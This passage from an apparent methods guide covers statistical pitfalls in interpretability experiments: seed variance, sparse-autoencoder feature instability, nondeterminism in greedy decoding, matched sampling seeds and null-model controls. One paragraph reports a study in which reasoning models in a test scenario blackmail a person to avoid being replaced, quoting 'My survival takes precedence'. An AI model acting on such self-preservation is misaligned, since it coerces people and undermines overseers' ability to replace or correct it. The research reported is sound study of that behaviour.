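| 5 | 100 | 1 | 500 | 3.2 + 4 + 3.2 = 10.4 | 3.2 |
| 5 | 1,000 | 1 | 5,000 | 3.2 + 0.4 + 0.3 = 3.9 | 2.0 |

Five runs with 500 answers in total give a more precise estimate than one run with 100,000 answers. Even an unlimited number of answers from a single run would leave a standard error of 4.

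An experimenter with only one run would not notice the problem, because the data from that run show only how much the effect varies between prompts and samples. The standard error calculated for the third row would be about 0.6, and the 95% interval would extend about 1.3 points either side of the estimate, when it should extend about 8.

The terms to include depend on the claim. If the claim is only that an intervention works in one released checkpoint, the run term is unnecessary and a single checkpoint is enough. The run term matters for claims such as "fine-tuning on this data creates a refusal direction", which are about what the training tends to produce.

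The formula also assumes that every prompt responds the same way in each run, apart from the residual. If some prompts respond strongly in one run and weakly in another, we need to add the run-by-prompt variance divided by *R* × *P*. Taking more samples per prompt does not reduce this term either.

### How much can fine-tuning runs differ?

In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) fine-tuned models to reason in Greek and spent weeks comparing training datasets and recipes. They then trained one version of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B three times, changing only the seed, which determined the order of the data and the starting values of the small set of weights added for fine-tuning. They tested the model on the same benchmark each time, using greedy decoding.

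| Seed | Average score | Answers not in the requested format | Reasoning in Greek |
|---|---|---|---|
| 42 | 76.2 | 10% | 100% |
| 43 | 68.7 | 41% | 100% |
| 44 | 76.4 | 3% | 100% |

The 7.7-point range across three runs was larger than every difference between recipes that they had been trying to explain, so they dropped five conclusions. They put the sampling error from the choice of 1,000 questions at ±3.4 points and describe the training variation as about twice as large, but this compares a full range with a margin of error. If ±3.4 is a 95% margin, the standard deviations are 4.4 points for training and 1.7 for the choice of questions, so the training variance is about six times the sampling variance.

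Some other measures were much more stable. All three models reasoned in Greek, and the typical length of their reasoning was between 132 and 152 words. But the share of badly formatted answers varied even more than the scores. A study therefore needs the run-to-run variation of the particular measure it reports.

For an intervention experiment, that measure is the effect of the intervention. It could vary less between runs than the raw score, because the comparison with the untouched model removes whatever makes a run good or bad overall. It could also vary more if different runs use different components. Kirouane and Petrocheilos did not intervene on the Greek models' activations, so their results can't show which is true.

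### Three seeds say little about the spread

Three runs can reveal a large problem, but they give a very uncertain estimate of the standard deviation. Kirouane and Petrocheilos calculate a 95% interval of 2.3 to 27.7 points for their estimate of 4.4 points. If more seeds had produced the same estimate, the same calculation, which assumes normally distributed scores, would give the following intervals.

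| Seeds | 95% interval for the standard deviation |
|---|---|
| 3 | 2.3 to 27.7 |
| 5 | 2.6 to 12.6 |
| 10 | 3.0 to 8.0 |
| 20 | 3.3 to 6.4 |

This uncertainty makes it hard to plan the next experiment. To detect a difference Δ between two recipes with 90% power at the 5% level, the number of seeds per recipe is roughly

*n* ≈ 2 × (3.24 × standard deviation / Δ)²

With a standard deviation of 4.4, the formula gives about 11 seeds for a difference of 6.3 points, the largest in the Greek study, and about 40 for a difference of 3.2 points. But if we instead use the two ends of the three-seed interval for the standard deviation, the number needed for 6.3 points ranges from 3 to about 400.

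The scores may also not be normally distributed. Two of the Greek runs were almost identical and one was much worse, which could mean that training occasionally fails. If one run in ten fails, an experiment with three seeds will have no failed runs 73% of the time, and the experimenter will conclude that training is very stable. Listing the result for each seed is better than giving only a mean and standard deviation.

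#### Why the best seed should not stand alone

The best of several runs scores higher than a typical run even if the seeds differ only by luck. For normally distributed scores, the best of three is on average 0.85 standard deviations above the mean, the best of five 1.16, and the best of ten 1.54. With a standard deviation of 4.4 points, choosing the best of five adds about 5 points. Comparing the best of five runs of one method with a single run of another can therefore show a sizeable advantage even if the methods are equally good.

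Leaving out a run because it "failed to train" has a similar effect, unless the experimenter set the exclusion rule beforehand and applied it to every method. Reporting only the control direction with the smallest effect also makes the target look more specific. The sets of random heads that Xu drew in Pythia 1B differed enough that this kind of selection could make a large difference.

An experimenter can choose the best run for practical use or further study, but should choose it using one dataset, measure its effect on another, and report the number of runs and the results of the others. The chosen run's result describes that model, while the results from all the runs describe the training method.

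### Do two autoencoders find the same features?

Many interventions ablate or amplify a feature from a sparse autoencoder, which splits a model's activations into features. Its encoder determines how active each feature is, and its decoder gives each feature the direction it adds to the reconstructed activation. It is easy to forget that the autoencoder is also trained from random weights, and that different starting weights can produce different features from the same model and data.

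In 2024, *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* reported that its training was robust across two seeds. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, found much less agreement between seeds for larger autoencoders of a newer type, TopK, which keeps only the *k* most active features at each token. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 TopK autoencoders on GPT-2, and Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, varied *k* in TopK autoencoders on Pythia-70M.

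| Study and model | Autoencoders | What counts as agreement | Features that agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paulo and Belrose, Pythia-160M | 2 | Encoder and decoder directions both match | 42% |
| Paulo and Belrose, Llama 3 8B | 2 | Encoder and decoder directions both match | 30% |
| Gerasimov and colleagues, GPT-2 | 96 | Decoder direction matches in at least 95% of the other runs | 52% |
| Lim and colleagues, Pythia-70M, *k* = 64 | 3 | Decoder direction matches in both other runs | 64% |
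| Lim and colleagues, Pythia-70M, *k* = 256 | 3 | Decoder direction matches in both other runs | 3% |

All three studies count two directions as a match if their cosine is at least 0.7, but their other requirements differ, so the percentages are not directly comparable. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) reports both a loose and a strict measure, which makes comparison easier. The autoencoders within each comparison saw the same data in the same order, so the percentages reflect only the effect of the starting weights. Agreement would probably be lower if the data varied too.

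The 3% figure for *k* = 256 is low partly because many features were hardly ever active. Only 21% of the features fired at least 100 times on 1.3 million tokens of test text. Even among those, only about 16% were stable.

Adding more autoencoders finds more matches, but slowly. With nine seeds on Pythia-160M, about 35% of one autoencoder's features still had no match in any of the other eight. Some of these unmatched features had clear, accurate descriptions, so a convincing description does not show that a feature will reappear with another seed.

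Feature stability also depends on the type of autoencoder. In GPT-2, an older type that uses a penalty to keep most features inactive had 81% stable features, and almost none of its features were consistently absent from other runs. But it explained less of the variance in the activations (83%, compared with 89% for the TopK autoencoder in the table).

#### What an unstable feature may mean

Autoencoders can disagree even when their features are not noise. Suppose the model stores some information in a plane. Any two perpendicular directions in that plane describe the information equally well, so one autoencoder may learn north and east while another learns northeast and southeast. No direction from one closely matches a direction from the other, since the cosine between them is at most 0.71, but both pairs span the same plane.

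Gerasimov and colleagues found signs of this in GPT-2. The features that rarely reappeared were concentrated in a smaller set of dimensions, which stayed much the same from run to run. In such a case, the whole subspace is a better intervention target than any single feature in it. The features that rarely reappeared also mattered less individually. Removing a sample of them from the reconstructed activations harmed the model's predictions less than removing a quarter as many stable features.

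Lim and colleagues found that six statistics from one autoencoder predict fairly well which of its features will reappear when it is retrained. Given one stable and one unstable feature, their classifier ranks the stable one higher about 87% of the time. Features with close neighbours in the same autoencoder were more likely to reappear than isolated ones. Researchers can use this method to choose features for an experiment when they don't have enough compute to retrain the autoencoder.

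#### Testing the effect instead of the direction

For an intervention, the important question is whether ablating the matching feature from another autoencoder has the same effect. Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, tested this in image models. Let δ be the change in the model's output when Li ablates a feature, and δ′ the change when Li ablates its match. The error, with both sums taken over the test images, is

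error = Σ‖δ′ − δ‖² / Σ‖δ‖²

Li counted the ablations as equivalent if this error was at most 0.25, meaning the difference between the two effects was at most half the size of the original effect. Between 12% and 70% of matched pairs passed, depending on the model, the layer and the number of features. No pair passed when the second autoencoder had random decoder directions, or when Li shuffled the matches among trained features.

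Two features can point in exactly the same direction and still fail the test, because they may be active on different parts of the input. Li showed this by swapping the encoders between features in an autoencoder while keeping every decoder direction. None of the pairs passed, even though their directions matched perfectly. Comparing what two features add to the activations is a better shortcut. It does not require running the later layers, and it mispredicted the outcome for at most 1.3% of pairs in each setting on the main test images.

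The percentages may differ in language models, but the test would work the same way. Suppose ablating a feature changes a language model's answer and no feature from a second autoencoder has the same effect. It is still true that removing that direction changes the answer, but this gives little support to the claim that the feature is one of the units the model computes with.

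## Does greedy decoding make an intervention experiment reproducible?

Greedy decoding removes the randomness of token sampling, but it doesn't guarantee that an intervention experiment is reproducible. The model always picks the token with the highest logit, so the sampling seed no longer matters. However, computers round the results of arithmetic, and differences in rounding between runs can change the logits slightly, which can change the output. A difference between a steered and an unsteered run may therefore come from rounding, not just from the steering.

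### From a rounding error to a different text

Because computers round after each addition, a sum can depend on the order of the additions. For example, a computer that keeps three significant digits rounds 1,230 + 4 = 1,234 back to 1,230, and adding a second 4 again changes nothing. But if it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,230 + 8 = 1,238, which rounds to 1,240.

A language model adds up thousands of products to compute a single value, and a graphics processor (GPU) divides this work among many cores. According to Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), the unpredictable order in which the cores finish does not cause unstable outputs when a model generates text, although this is a common explanation. The usual routines fix the order of additions in advance, so the same matrix multiplication, repeated 1,000 times on a GPU, gave identical results each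 time.

However, the order in which the routines add numbers depends on the shape of the batch, the set of prompts that the GPU processes together. In a large batch, each core can compute whole sums on its own. In a small batch, that approach would leave some cores idle, so the routine may split each sum across several cores and then combine the parts. The arithmetic for one prompt therefore depends on how many other prompts are in the batch. Batch-invariant routines use the same order for every batch size, but most routines do not. On a public service, the batch size depends on how many other people are sending requests, which the user can't see or control.

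These tiny differences change the output only when the two most likely tokens are nearly tied. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) shows an example where one run gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%, while another gave "have" 46.65% and "know" 46.64%. The logit difference had moved from about 0.125 to almost zero. Each chosen token becomes part of the context for later ones, so the rest of the two texts can be quite different.

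Thinking Machines Lab asked Qwen3-235B to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times with greedy decoding, generating 1,000 tokens each time. This produced 80 different texts, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 outputs were identical for the first 102 tokens, but at token 103, 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave "New York City". With batch-invariant routines, all 1,000 outputs were identical throughout. These routines are slower. In a separate test with a smaller model, generating 1,000 short texts took 42 seconds instead of 26, even with an improved attention routine.

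### How much the number format matters

Most models run in a 16-bit format, BF16 or FP16, which rounds much more coarsely than the 32-bit format FP32. In *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026) ran Qwen2.5-0.5B on the same text twice, once alone and once in a batch of 32, and counted how often the top token changed over 32,640 positions.

| Format | Smallest change they observed in the gap between the top two logits | Positions where the top token changed |
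|---|---|---|
| BF16 | 0.0625 | 320 (1.0%) |
| FP16 | 0.0078 | 45 (0.1%) |
| FP32 | 0.000001 | 0 |

The middle column matches the gap between adjacent numbers in each format for values from 8 to 16. For example, BF16 cannot store anything between 10 and 10.0625, so two tokens whose true logits differ by less than 0.0625 can end up exactly tied.

Changes at 1% of positions add up over a longer text. If each token independently had a 1% chance of changing, 63% of texts would differ somewhere in their first 100 tokens. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty had a fine-tuned version of the model answer 256 maths questions in BF16, and 53.8% of the answers, which were about 120 tokens long, differed between the two batch sizes.

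Yuan and colleagues measured the effect on benchmark scores. They ran four models with greedy decoding in 12 settings, combining two types of GPU, two or four GPUs, and three batch sizes. Scores varied most for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B on AIME'24, a set of competition maths problems. Its accuracy had a standard deviation across the settings of 9.15 percentage points in BF16, 5.74 in FP16, and zero in FP32. AIME'24 has only 30 problems, so 9 points is about three of them. On MATH500's 500 problems, the same model's standard deviation was 1.04 points in BF16 and 0.12 in FP32. Long chains of reasoning increase the variation because they give a near-tie more chances to occur.

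Changing the number format on a single GPU can also change the text. In *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*, Du, Khan and colleagues (2026) compared BF16 with FP16 and found that between 49% and 100% of prompts gave different outputs, depending on the model and benchmark. Repeated runs in the same format were bit-identical, so repeating the experiment in one format would not have revealed the difference. With TinyLlama-1.1B, the outputs differed on 59 of 100 maths prompts, and in 30 of those the top two tokens were exactly tied where the outputs first differed. For prompts whose outputs agreed, the typical gap between the top two tokens at matched positions was 5.9 logits.

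Raising the precision of only part of the model does not reliably make greedy decoding reproducible. Du and colleagues recomputed the final step, which turns the last activation into logits, in FP32 whenever the top two tokens were almost tied. On one type of GPU, this raised the share of identical outputs by 22–36 percentage points in the models where it worked best, but the benefit disappeared at batch sizes of eight or more. Extending FP32 to earlier layers reduced agreement from 63% to 44%.

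The text can change without changing the result. On a set of programming problems, only 26.2% of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct's programs were identical in the two formats, but 97.6% had the same test outcome. On maths problems, though, switching formats changed whether the final answer was correct for 19% of prompts. An experimenter should therefore measure the noise in the quantity the study reports, rather than in the whole text.

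Single examples of divergence are hard to reproduce. Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, ran one prompt by itself and in several kinds of batch through Qwen3-8B. In a batch of eight copies, the output changed at token 58, while batches of 32 and 128 copies gave the original text. Five later repeats of the sweep showed no change at any batch size. The example shows that batching can change a greedy output, but not how often it does so.

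### When the experiment fits something

When an intervention involves a search or a fitted direction, numerical differences can grow even without any text generation. In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) planted pathways in GPT-2 that are inactive on all normal prompts, so they knew which interventions produced the expected answer through a pathway the model doesn't normally use, like the dormant pathway in subspace patching. They then scored several methods for detecting these cases on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

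They ran one configuration again on a different GPU, with the same code, settings and seed.

| | Original GPU | Second GPU |
|---|---|---|
| Successful interventions that relied on a planted pathway | 246 of 1,024 (24%) | 66 of 853 (8%) |
| Detection score of an earlier method | 0.72 | 0.51 |
| Detection score of Liu and Chen's method | 0.86 | 0.76 |

On the second GPU, the earlier method was no better than guessing. Sampling error may explain part of the change in the scores, since the second run had only 66 cases to detect, but the drop from 24% to 8% is much too large to be sampling error alone.

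Liu and Chen attribute the differences to two steps. One uses an optimiser to search for the best direction to patch. The optimiser makes 150 or more small updates, so an early rounding difference can lead it to a different direction. The other step decomposes the activations into principal directions. If two of these explain nearly equal variance, rounding can rotate them, and the same seed will then select different directions for the planted pathways. The original GPT-2 runs already used FP32, so higher precision does not solve the problem here.

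If results differ between two machines, an experimenter can find out which step is responsible by saving the fitted directions from the first machine and loading them on the second. If the results then agree, the difference came from the fitting. For a general claim, it is better to repeat the fit with several seeds and average the results. Liu and Chen report only averages over many configurations for this reason.

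### Giving both runs the same arithmetic

A steered run and its unsteered baseline should have the same batch shape, number format and code path. An experimenter can easily break this rule by accident, for example by generating the baseline answers with fast serving software in batches of 64 and the steered answers one at a time with research code that can edit activations. The two sets of answers would then differ even if the steering did nothing.

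Changing the attention routine alone can change many of a model's answers. When Verma switched Qwen3-8B from one standard routine to another, 52–55% of its answers to 256 maths questions changed, compared with 0.86% between repeated runs with the same routine. Code that reads or edits attention patterns often has to use a slower routine that exposes them, so adding the intervention can also change the routine. Prefix caching, which reuses stored computations when prompts share a beginning, can also change the generated text.

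The zero-vector control measures these effects. The experimenter keeps the hook, the code that edits activations during the run, but uses it to add a vector of zeros. This leaves every activation unchanged, so any change in the output must come from how the program runs.

| Comparison | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Zero vector, run twice in the same batch | Variation between identical runs |
| Zero vector and no hook | The effect of the code path |
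| Zero vector in batches of different sizes | The effect of batch shape |
| Zero vector and steering vector, in the same batch shape | The effect of steering |

Some programs skip the hook when the steering strength is zero, which defeats the purpose of the control, so it is worth checking that the hook runs. In activation patching, the equivalent control is to save an activation and patch it back into the same prompt. This also tests whether the experimenter saved and restored the right layer and position. For ablation, the hook can multiply the component's output by one.

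Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty used a similar check, which they call an identity control. They ran each text alone twice before putting it into a batch. The top token never changed between those two runs, so they could attribute the changes that appeared in batches to batching.

The noise floor has to be measured at the batch sizes and prompt lengths that the experiment will use. Batching changed the gap between the top two logits at about 54% of positions in 256-token texts, but changed nothing in 512-token texts at any batch size tested. At 320 tokens, batches of 8 and 16 caused changes but a batch of 32 did not. Apparently the software used the same order of additions with and without batching for some combinations of batch size and text length. A noise floor measured only at 512 tokens would have been zero, which is wrong for the other lengths.

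In the BF16 test above, the gap between the top two logits changed with a standard deviation of 0.084, and 99.9% of the changes were below 0.375. An effect of several logits, such as the −8 in the invented Colosseum example, is far outside this range. An effect of 0.1 on a single prompt could be rounding noise if the two runs had different batch shapes. Averaging over 100 prompts would reduce the noise to about 0.008 if the rounding errors were independent. They may not be independent, because the same batch shape always gives the same errors, so the experimenter should also check that the average effect of the zero vector is close to zero.

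If the zero-vector runs are identical to the last bit, any change under steering is caused by the added vector, but it may have nothing to do with the vector's meaning. A vector far too small to convey a concept can change which of two nearly tied tokens is chosen, and so change the text that follows, just as rounding does. "Steering changed 40% of the greedy outputs" is therefore weak evidence about a concept until the experimenter knows how many outputs a random vector of the same length changes.

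### Scoring a text instead of generating one

The experimenter can avoid divergence altogether by giving the model a fixed text and reading its logits. Both runs then process exactly the same tokens. An intervention, or a rounding error, can change the probability of each token, but it cannot change which token comes next, so a small difference does not grow into a different text. For an answer made up of the tokens *t*₁, *t*₂, … , *t*ₙ, the effect is

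effect = Σ [log *p*(*t*ᵢ with the intervention) − log *p*(*t*ᵢ without it)]

where each probability depends on the prompt and on the answer's earlier tokens. When Pearson-Vogel and colleagues read off the probability of "yes" after the words "The answer is", they used the one-token version of this.

The disadvantage is that the experimenter has to choose the text. If steering makes the model less likely to write "I can't help with that", the experimenter still doesn't know whether it would help, refuse in other words, or produce nonsense. The steered model might also almost never write the chosen text, in which case the probabilities of the later tokens measure its behaviour in a situation it would not normally reach.

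| Method | Question it answers | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring a fixed text | How does the intervention change the probability of this particular answer? | Ignores answers that the experimenter did not choose |
| Greedy decoding | Does the intervention change the answer that the model builds from its top choices? | Hides changes in probability that don't alter a top choice, and turns tiny ones into different texts |
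| Repeated sampling | How does the intervention change the frequency of each kind of answer? | Needs many samples, and a way to classify them |

Fixed-text scoring is usually the best choice for a claim about a mechanism, such as which head supplies a name. A claim about behaviour, such as how often a model refuses, needs repeated sampling. Greedy decoding is a quick way to look at examples, but it is rarely the best measure for either kind of claim. Yuan and colleagues also recommend averaging over several sampled runs if there is enough compute, and using FP32 when reporting a single greedy run.

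### One output or many?

Greedy decoding can misrepresent effect sizes, even making a small effect look larger than a big one. In an invented example, a model's first token decides whether it refuses a request. One steering vector lowers the chance of refusal by 40 points, from 95% to 55%, and another lowers it by 4 points, from 52% to 48%. Under greedy decoding, the first vector appears to have no effect because refusal is still the most likely choice, while the second turns a refusal into compliance.

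In *Stochastic CHAOS*, Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026) make the broadest case against relying on single outputs. They argue that a language model defines a probability distribution over answers, and that evaluating one answer per prompt hides most of it. In their experiments, single greedy runs underestimated both models' abilities and their failure rates. Rare harmful answers appeared only with many samples and varied prompts. They prefer stable answer frequencies and meanings to bit-identical outputs, but accept that bit-identical outputs are valuable for debugging and audits.

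Their argument is convincing against using greedy decoding as the only measure, but much less convincing against deterministic arithmetic. Batch-invariant routines do not force a model to pick its top token. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) explains that a sampled run is also reproducible if the weights, the context, the random number generator's state and the numerical environment are fixed. An experimenter can draw 1,000 varied answers and still regenerate any one of them exactly. A seed alone does not guarantee this on a commercial service, because it does not control the batch or the model version.

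The case for sampling is stronger for models that reason at length before answering. Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) studied four such models in *Thought Branches*, using a test scenario where a model can blackmail someone to avoid being replaced. They built on an approach from *Thought Anchors* (2025) that regenerates the reasoning from the start of each sentence. For every sentence in 20 reasoning texts per model, they generated 100 continuations and counted how often the model still chose blackmail.

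Some of the reasoning texts contained statements such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations". When Macar and colleagues deleted these statements and kept only continuations in which the idea never came back, the distribution of outcomes hardly changed, even though someone who read a single text might take such a statement as the reason for the blackmail. Sentences that formed a plan had a larger effect. They also found that models often restate a deleted idea later on, so deleting a sentence once can make it look less important than it is.

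In another experiment, they gave a model multiple-choice questions with a hint towards a wrong answer, and selected 40 questions where the hint raised the chance of that answer by at least 10 percentage points. They then copied the beginning of the hinted reasoning into a prompt without the hint and sampled 100 answers. As they copied more of the text, the wrong answer usually became gradually more common, with no single decisive sentence. A greedy run from each point would have shown only whether the final answer had switched, and missed the gradual change.

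These experiments changed the reasoning text rather than the activations, but the lesson also applies to steering a reasoning model. Macar and colleagues consider a handful of seeds insufficient for causal claims. With 100 samples per condition, the standard error is at most 5 percentage points for a frequency and at most about 7 for the difference between two conditions, so even then an experiment on a single prompt can detect only fairly large effects.

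The argument for determinism is that the intervention is the only difference between the two runs, so a single pair is enough to show that the vector changed an output. With ordinary sampling, the experimenter can only compare averages. Determinism therefore helps when tracing one computation or looking for a bug, but one pair of runs does not show how often the vector would change other outputs.

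### Matched sampling seeds

It is possible to get some of both benefits by using the same random numbers in the steered and unsteered runs. One way to sample a token is to add a random number to every logit and pick the token with the highest total:

next token = the token *v* with the largest ℓ*ᵥ* + *g*ᵥ, where *g*ᵥ = −ln(−ln *u*ᵥ)

Here ℓ*ᵥ* is the token's logit, and *u*ᵥ is a fresh random number between 0 and 1. (For temperatures other than 1, the program first divides the logits by the temperature.) This method, called the Gumbel-max trick, picks each token with exactly its softmax probability. With matched seeds, the two runs use the same *g*ᵥ for each token at each position. If the intervention doesn't change the logits, the texts are identical. If it raises only one token's logit, the next choice either stays the same or switches to that token.

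Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues (2024), in *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models*, studied how a particular sentence would have turned out under an intervention. They worked out random numbers that could have produced the original sentence, then reused them to generate the sentence again with the changed model. Interventions meant to be narrow often had side effects. For example, changing how a model represents gender also altered completions that had nothing to do with gender. Other ways of sampling leave each token's probability unchanged but pair the original and changed texts differently, so what the model "would have written" depends partly on the choice of sampler, although the average effect does not.

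Matching the seeds makes estimates of that average more precise. Let *X* and *Y* be the scores of the unsteered and steered answers to one prompt:

variance of (*Y* − *X*) = variance of *X* + variance of *Y* − 2 × covariance of *X* and *Y*

The covariance is zero with separate seeds but usually positive with matched seeds, because a shared random draw tends to push both runs toward the same answer. Suppose steering raises the chance of "yes" from 20% to 25%, and "yes" and "no" are the only possible answers. With separate seeds, the variance is 0.16 + 0.1875 = 0.3475, and it takes about 3,500 pairs of answers to reach a standard error of 1 percentage point. With matched seeds, the answers differ only in the 5% of cases where steering turns a "no" into a "yes", so the variance is 0.0475 and about 475 pairs are enough.

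For a one-token answer like this, though, the experimenter can read both probabilities from the logits and needs no samples. Corvelo Benz, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025) point this out in *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation*, where they tested matched seeds for comparing different models. Matching reduced the number of samples needed to compare the 1- and 3-billion-parameter versions of Llama by 40% on one set of multiple-choice questions. The reduction reached 75% for very similar models and was essentially zero for very different ones. *Scoring What Matters* (2026) traces the general idea to common random numbers, a standard technique in computer simulation that is much older than language models.

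If *X* and *Y* have equal variances and correlation ρ, matched seeds reduce the number of samples needed by a fraction ρ. The correlation comes from the text that the two runs share. Once they pick different tokens, the same random numbers apply to different contexts. At position 40, for example, one text may have already named a city while the other is still describing the weather, so sharing a random number there is of no particular use. An extra word in one text has a similar effect, because it shifts every later random number to a different part of the sentence. After the texts diverge, the runs behave almost as if they had separate seeds.

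Matched seeds are therefore most useful for weak interventions and short answers. They would probably help little with strong steering of long texts, such as OLMo's stories. They also reduce only the residual term in the variance formula for prompts and training runs, so they can't substitute for more prompts or more training runs. But matching seeds requires nothing extra, and the result is at least as precise as with separate seeds, as long as the same random draw doesn't tend to help one run and hurt the other.

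Setting the same seed at the start of both programs may not give each prompt the same random numbers, because one program may process its prompts in a different order or in different batches. Deriving a separate seed for each prompt and sample is safer. The analysis should then treat each pair of answers as one observation, since the usual formula for two independent groups would ignore the gain in precision from matching.

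Matching seeds does change the result if the measure is how often one run's answer beats the other's. In the example above, with "yes" as the better answer, the steered run wins 20% of comparisons and loses 15% with separate seeds, but wins 5% and loses none with matched seeds. The gap between wins and losses is 5 points in both cases. With three or more conditions, such as several steering strengths, Corvelo Benz and colleagues show that the ranking by average win rate can depend on whether the seeds match, while the ranking by average score does not.

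## Would the analysis find the same result in an untrained network or by chance?

A reproducible result can still come from the analysis rather than from anything the model has learned. To check for this, researchers run the same analysis on a null model, a system that can't contain the proposed mechanism, such as a network with random weights. If the analysis finds the mechanism there too, finding it in the trained model is weak evidence that the model learned it.

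*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) is named after a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found spots in the salmon's brain whose signal predicted the emotions in the photographs, because it tested many spots without correcting for the number of tests.

To produce the same effect in a language model, the researchers gave BERT, an older model, random weights and ran 300 sentences from film reviews through it. They averaged the activations over each sentence and computed the principal components, the directions along which the activations vary most. Some components correlated with whether the review was positive, at the 5% significance level. A probe, a simple classifier trained on the activations, also predicted this better than chance.

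The correlations probably arose by chance, and the researchers expect that correcting for the number of tests would remove them. The probe's success is harder to attribute to chance because the activations do contain the information it uses. Random layers scramble the words, but "awful" and "wonderful" still produce different activations, and a classifier can learn which is which. The probe's success therefore doesn't show that the network has computed the sentiment.

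### Four ways an explanation can fail

*Dead Salmons* distinguishes four kinds of failure. The examples in the table are invented.

| Failure | Example | What helps |
|---|---|---|
| Estimation error | Another sample of prompts gives a different circuit | More data, several seeds, correction for multiple tests |
| Misspecification | Even the best circuit of the permitted size gets half the answers wrong | Reporting the remaining error, and trying other kinds of explanation |
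| Non-identifiability | Two circuits with no shared edges reproduce the behaviour equally well | Interventions for which the two circuits predict different results |
| Mismatch between measure and claim | A probe can read the sentiment, and the experimenter concludes that the model computes it | Null models, and experiments that test the claim itself |

In the BERT example, the correlations are a case of estimation error, and the conclusion about the probe is a case of mismatch. Null models are good at exposing these two types of failure but are little help with the other two.

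### Comparing a trained model with 100 random ones

The proposed test repeats the whole analysis on many random networks and calculates a rank p-value in the same way as for control interventions. The researchers tried it with 100 random networks per task. Probes for sentiment did much better than guessing in every layer of the trained BERT, but the test could not distinguish them from probes on random networks in any layer. Probes for parts of speech did better than those on random networks only in the middle layers.

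The other layers may still contain the information. Many English words have one usual part of speech, so a probe can often label a word correctly just by recognising it. Guessing is too low a baseline because comparing the probe with it credits the model with information that was already in the input. The probe's accuracy on random networks shows how much needs no training, and any accuracy above that on the trained network is what the trained layers add.

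In a third test, researchers checked whether Pythia-160M represents the latitude and longitude of places. They kept the trained embeddings, the vectors that stand for the input tokens, and randomised only the layers after them. A probe explained about 45% of the variance in the coordinates from the embeddings alone. Passing the embeddings through random layers reduced this to 38%, and the trained layers did slightly better than the random ones. By the final layers, the advantage was about 25 standard deviations of the random results. This number is large mainly because the random networks differed so little from one another, and the gain in accuracy could still be modest.

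### Which null model answers which question?

| Null model | Question it answers | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Fully random weights | Does the result require any training? | The network can't do the task, so an intervention may have nothing to change |
| Random layers, trained embeddings | Do the layers add to what the input vectors already contain? | The same |
| One reinitialised block | Does the result depend on what this part of the network learned? | Later layers receive activations unlike any they met in training |
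| Rotated representation | Is the result specific to individual neurons, or would any set of axes do? | Can't challenge a claim about a direction |
| Partly trained checkpoint | Did the mechanism appear together with the ability? | The checkpoint may already contain part of the mechanism |
| Network trained on something else | Did this particular training produce the result? | The other training may produce a similar mechanism |
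| Arbitrary labels | Can the method produce a relationship that the model never learned? | The labels may be easier or harder to fit than real ones |

Randomly rotating the activations makes sense as a control only for claims about single neurons, which a rotation mixes together. If *Q* is a random rotation and we replace every activation *h* with *Qh*, all lengths and angles stay the same. For any probe direction *w*, (*Qw*) · (*Qh*) = *w* · *h*, so an equally good probe exists for the rotated activations. A probe will therefore "fail" this test whatever the model has learned.

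"Random weights" can also mean several things. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia models and on several randomised versions of them. One version used the weights Pythia had before training. For others, they redrew every weight matrix but kept the mean and variance of the trained one, which gave results closer to the trained model's. They suspect this is because training changes the size of the weights. If so, the redrawn weights are the stricter control, because they rule out size alone as an explanation.

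In many settings, another language model could describe features from random networks about as accurately as features from the trained model. But features in later layers of the trained models responded to a wider variety of tokens, while most features in the random models still responded to only one or a few. The usual score did not reflect this difference because a feature that fires only on the word "bank" is easy to describe.

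Some findings pass this test by a wide margin. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) looked for readable features in the individual dimensions of three models' representations. None of 175 features reached the threshold for discovery in random versions of Qwen 3.5-4B and Gemma 3-4B, and 11 did in the random version of Mistral 7B. Average scores were 0.60 to 0.68 in the random models and 0.76 to 0.84 in the trained ones. Each model had only one random version, so no model's rank p-value can go below 1/2, but the gaps are large and in the same direction.

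For intervention experiments, a fully random network is often too weak a control. It can't complete the "John and Mary" sentences, so its logit difference stays near zero with or without a patch, and almost any head in a trained model will have a larger effect. Heap and colleagues had a similar problem when they replaced activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction and measured how much the model's predictions worsened. The measure was meaningless for random models because their predictions were very poor with or without the replacement.

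A model trained on something else is often a fairer comparison than an untrained one. *Language, Not Code Abstraction* (2026) tests how well small models predict people's brain responses to language. It uses random-weight models only to measure what training adds. For its main claim about content, it compares models trained on stories with models trained on code, because both went through the same training and evaluation.

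### Asking the method to find something arbitrary

Another approach keeps the trained model but tests the analysis on random labels. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) gave each word a random label in place of its part of speech, so a probe could learn the labels only by memorising words. On the language model ELMo, a linear probe got 97.2% of the real labels right and 71.2% of the random ones. A small neural network probe scored about the same on the real labels (97.3%) but much higher on the random ones (92.8%). Hewitt and Liang call the difference between the two scores selectivity, which was 26.0 points for the linear probe and 4.5 for the neural network probe.

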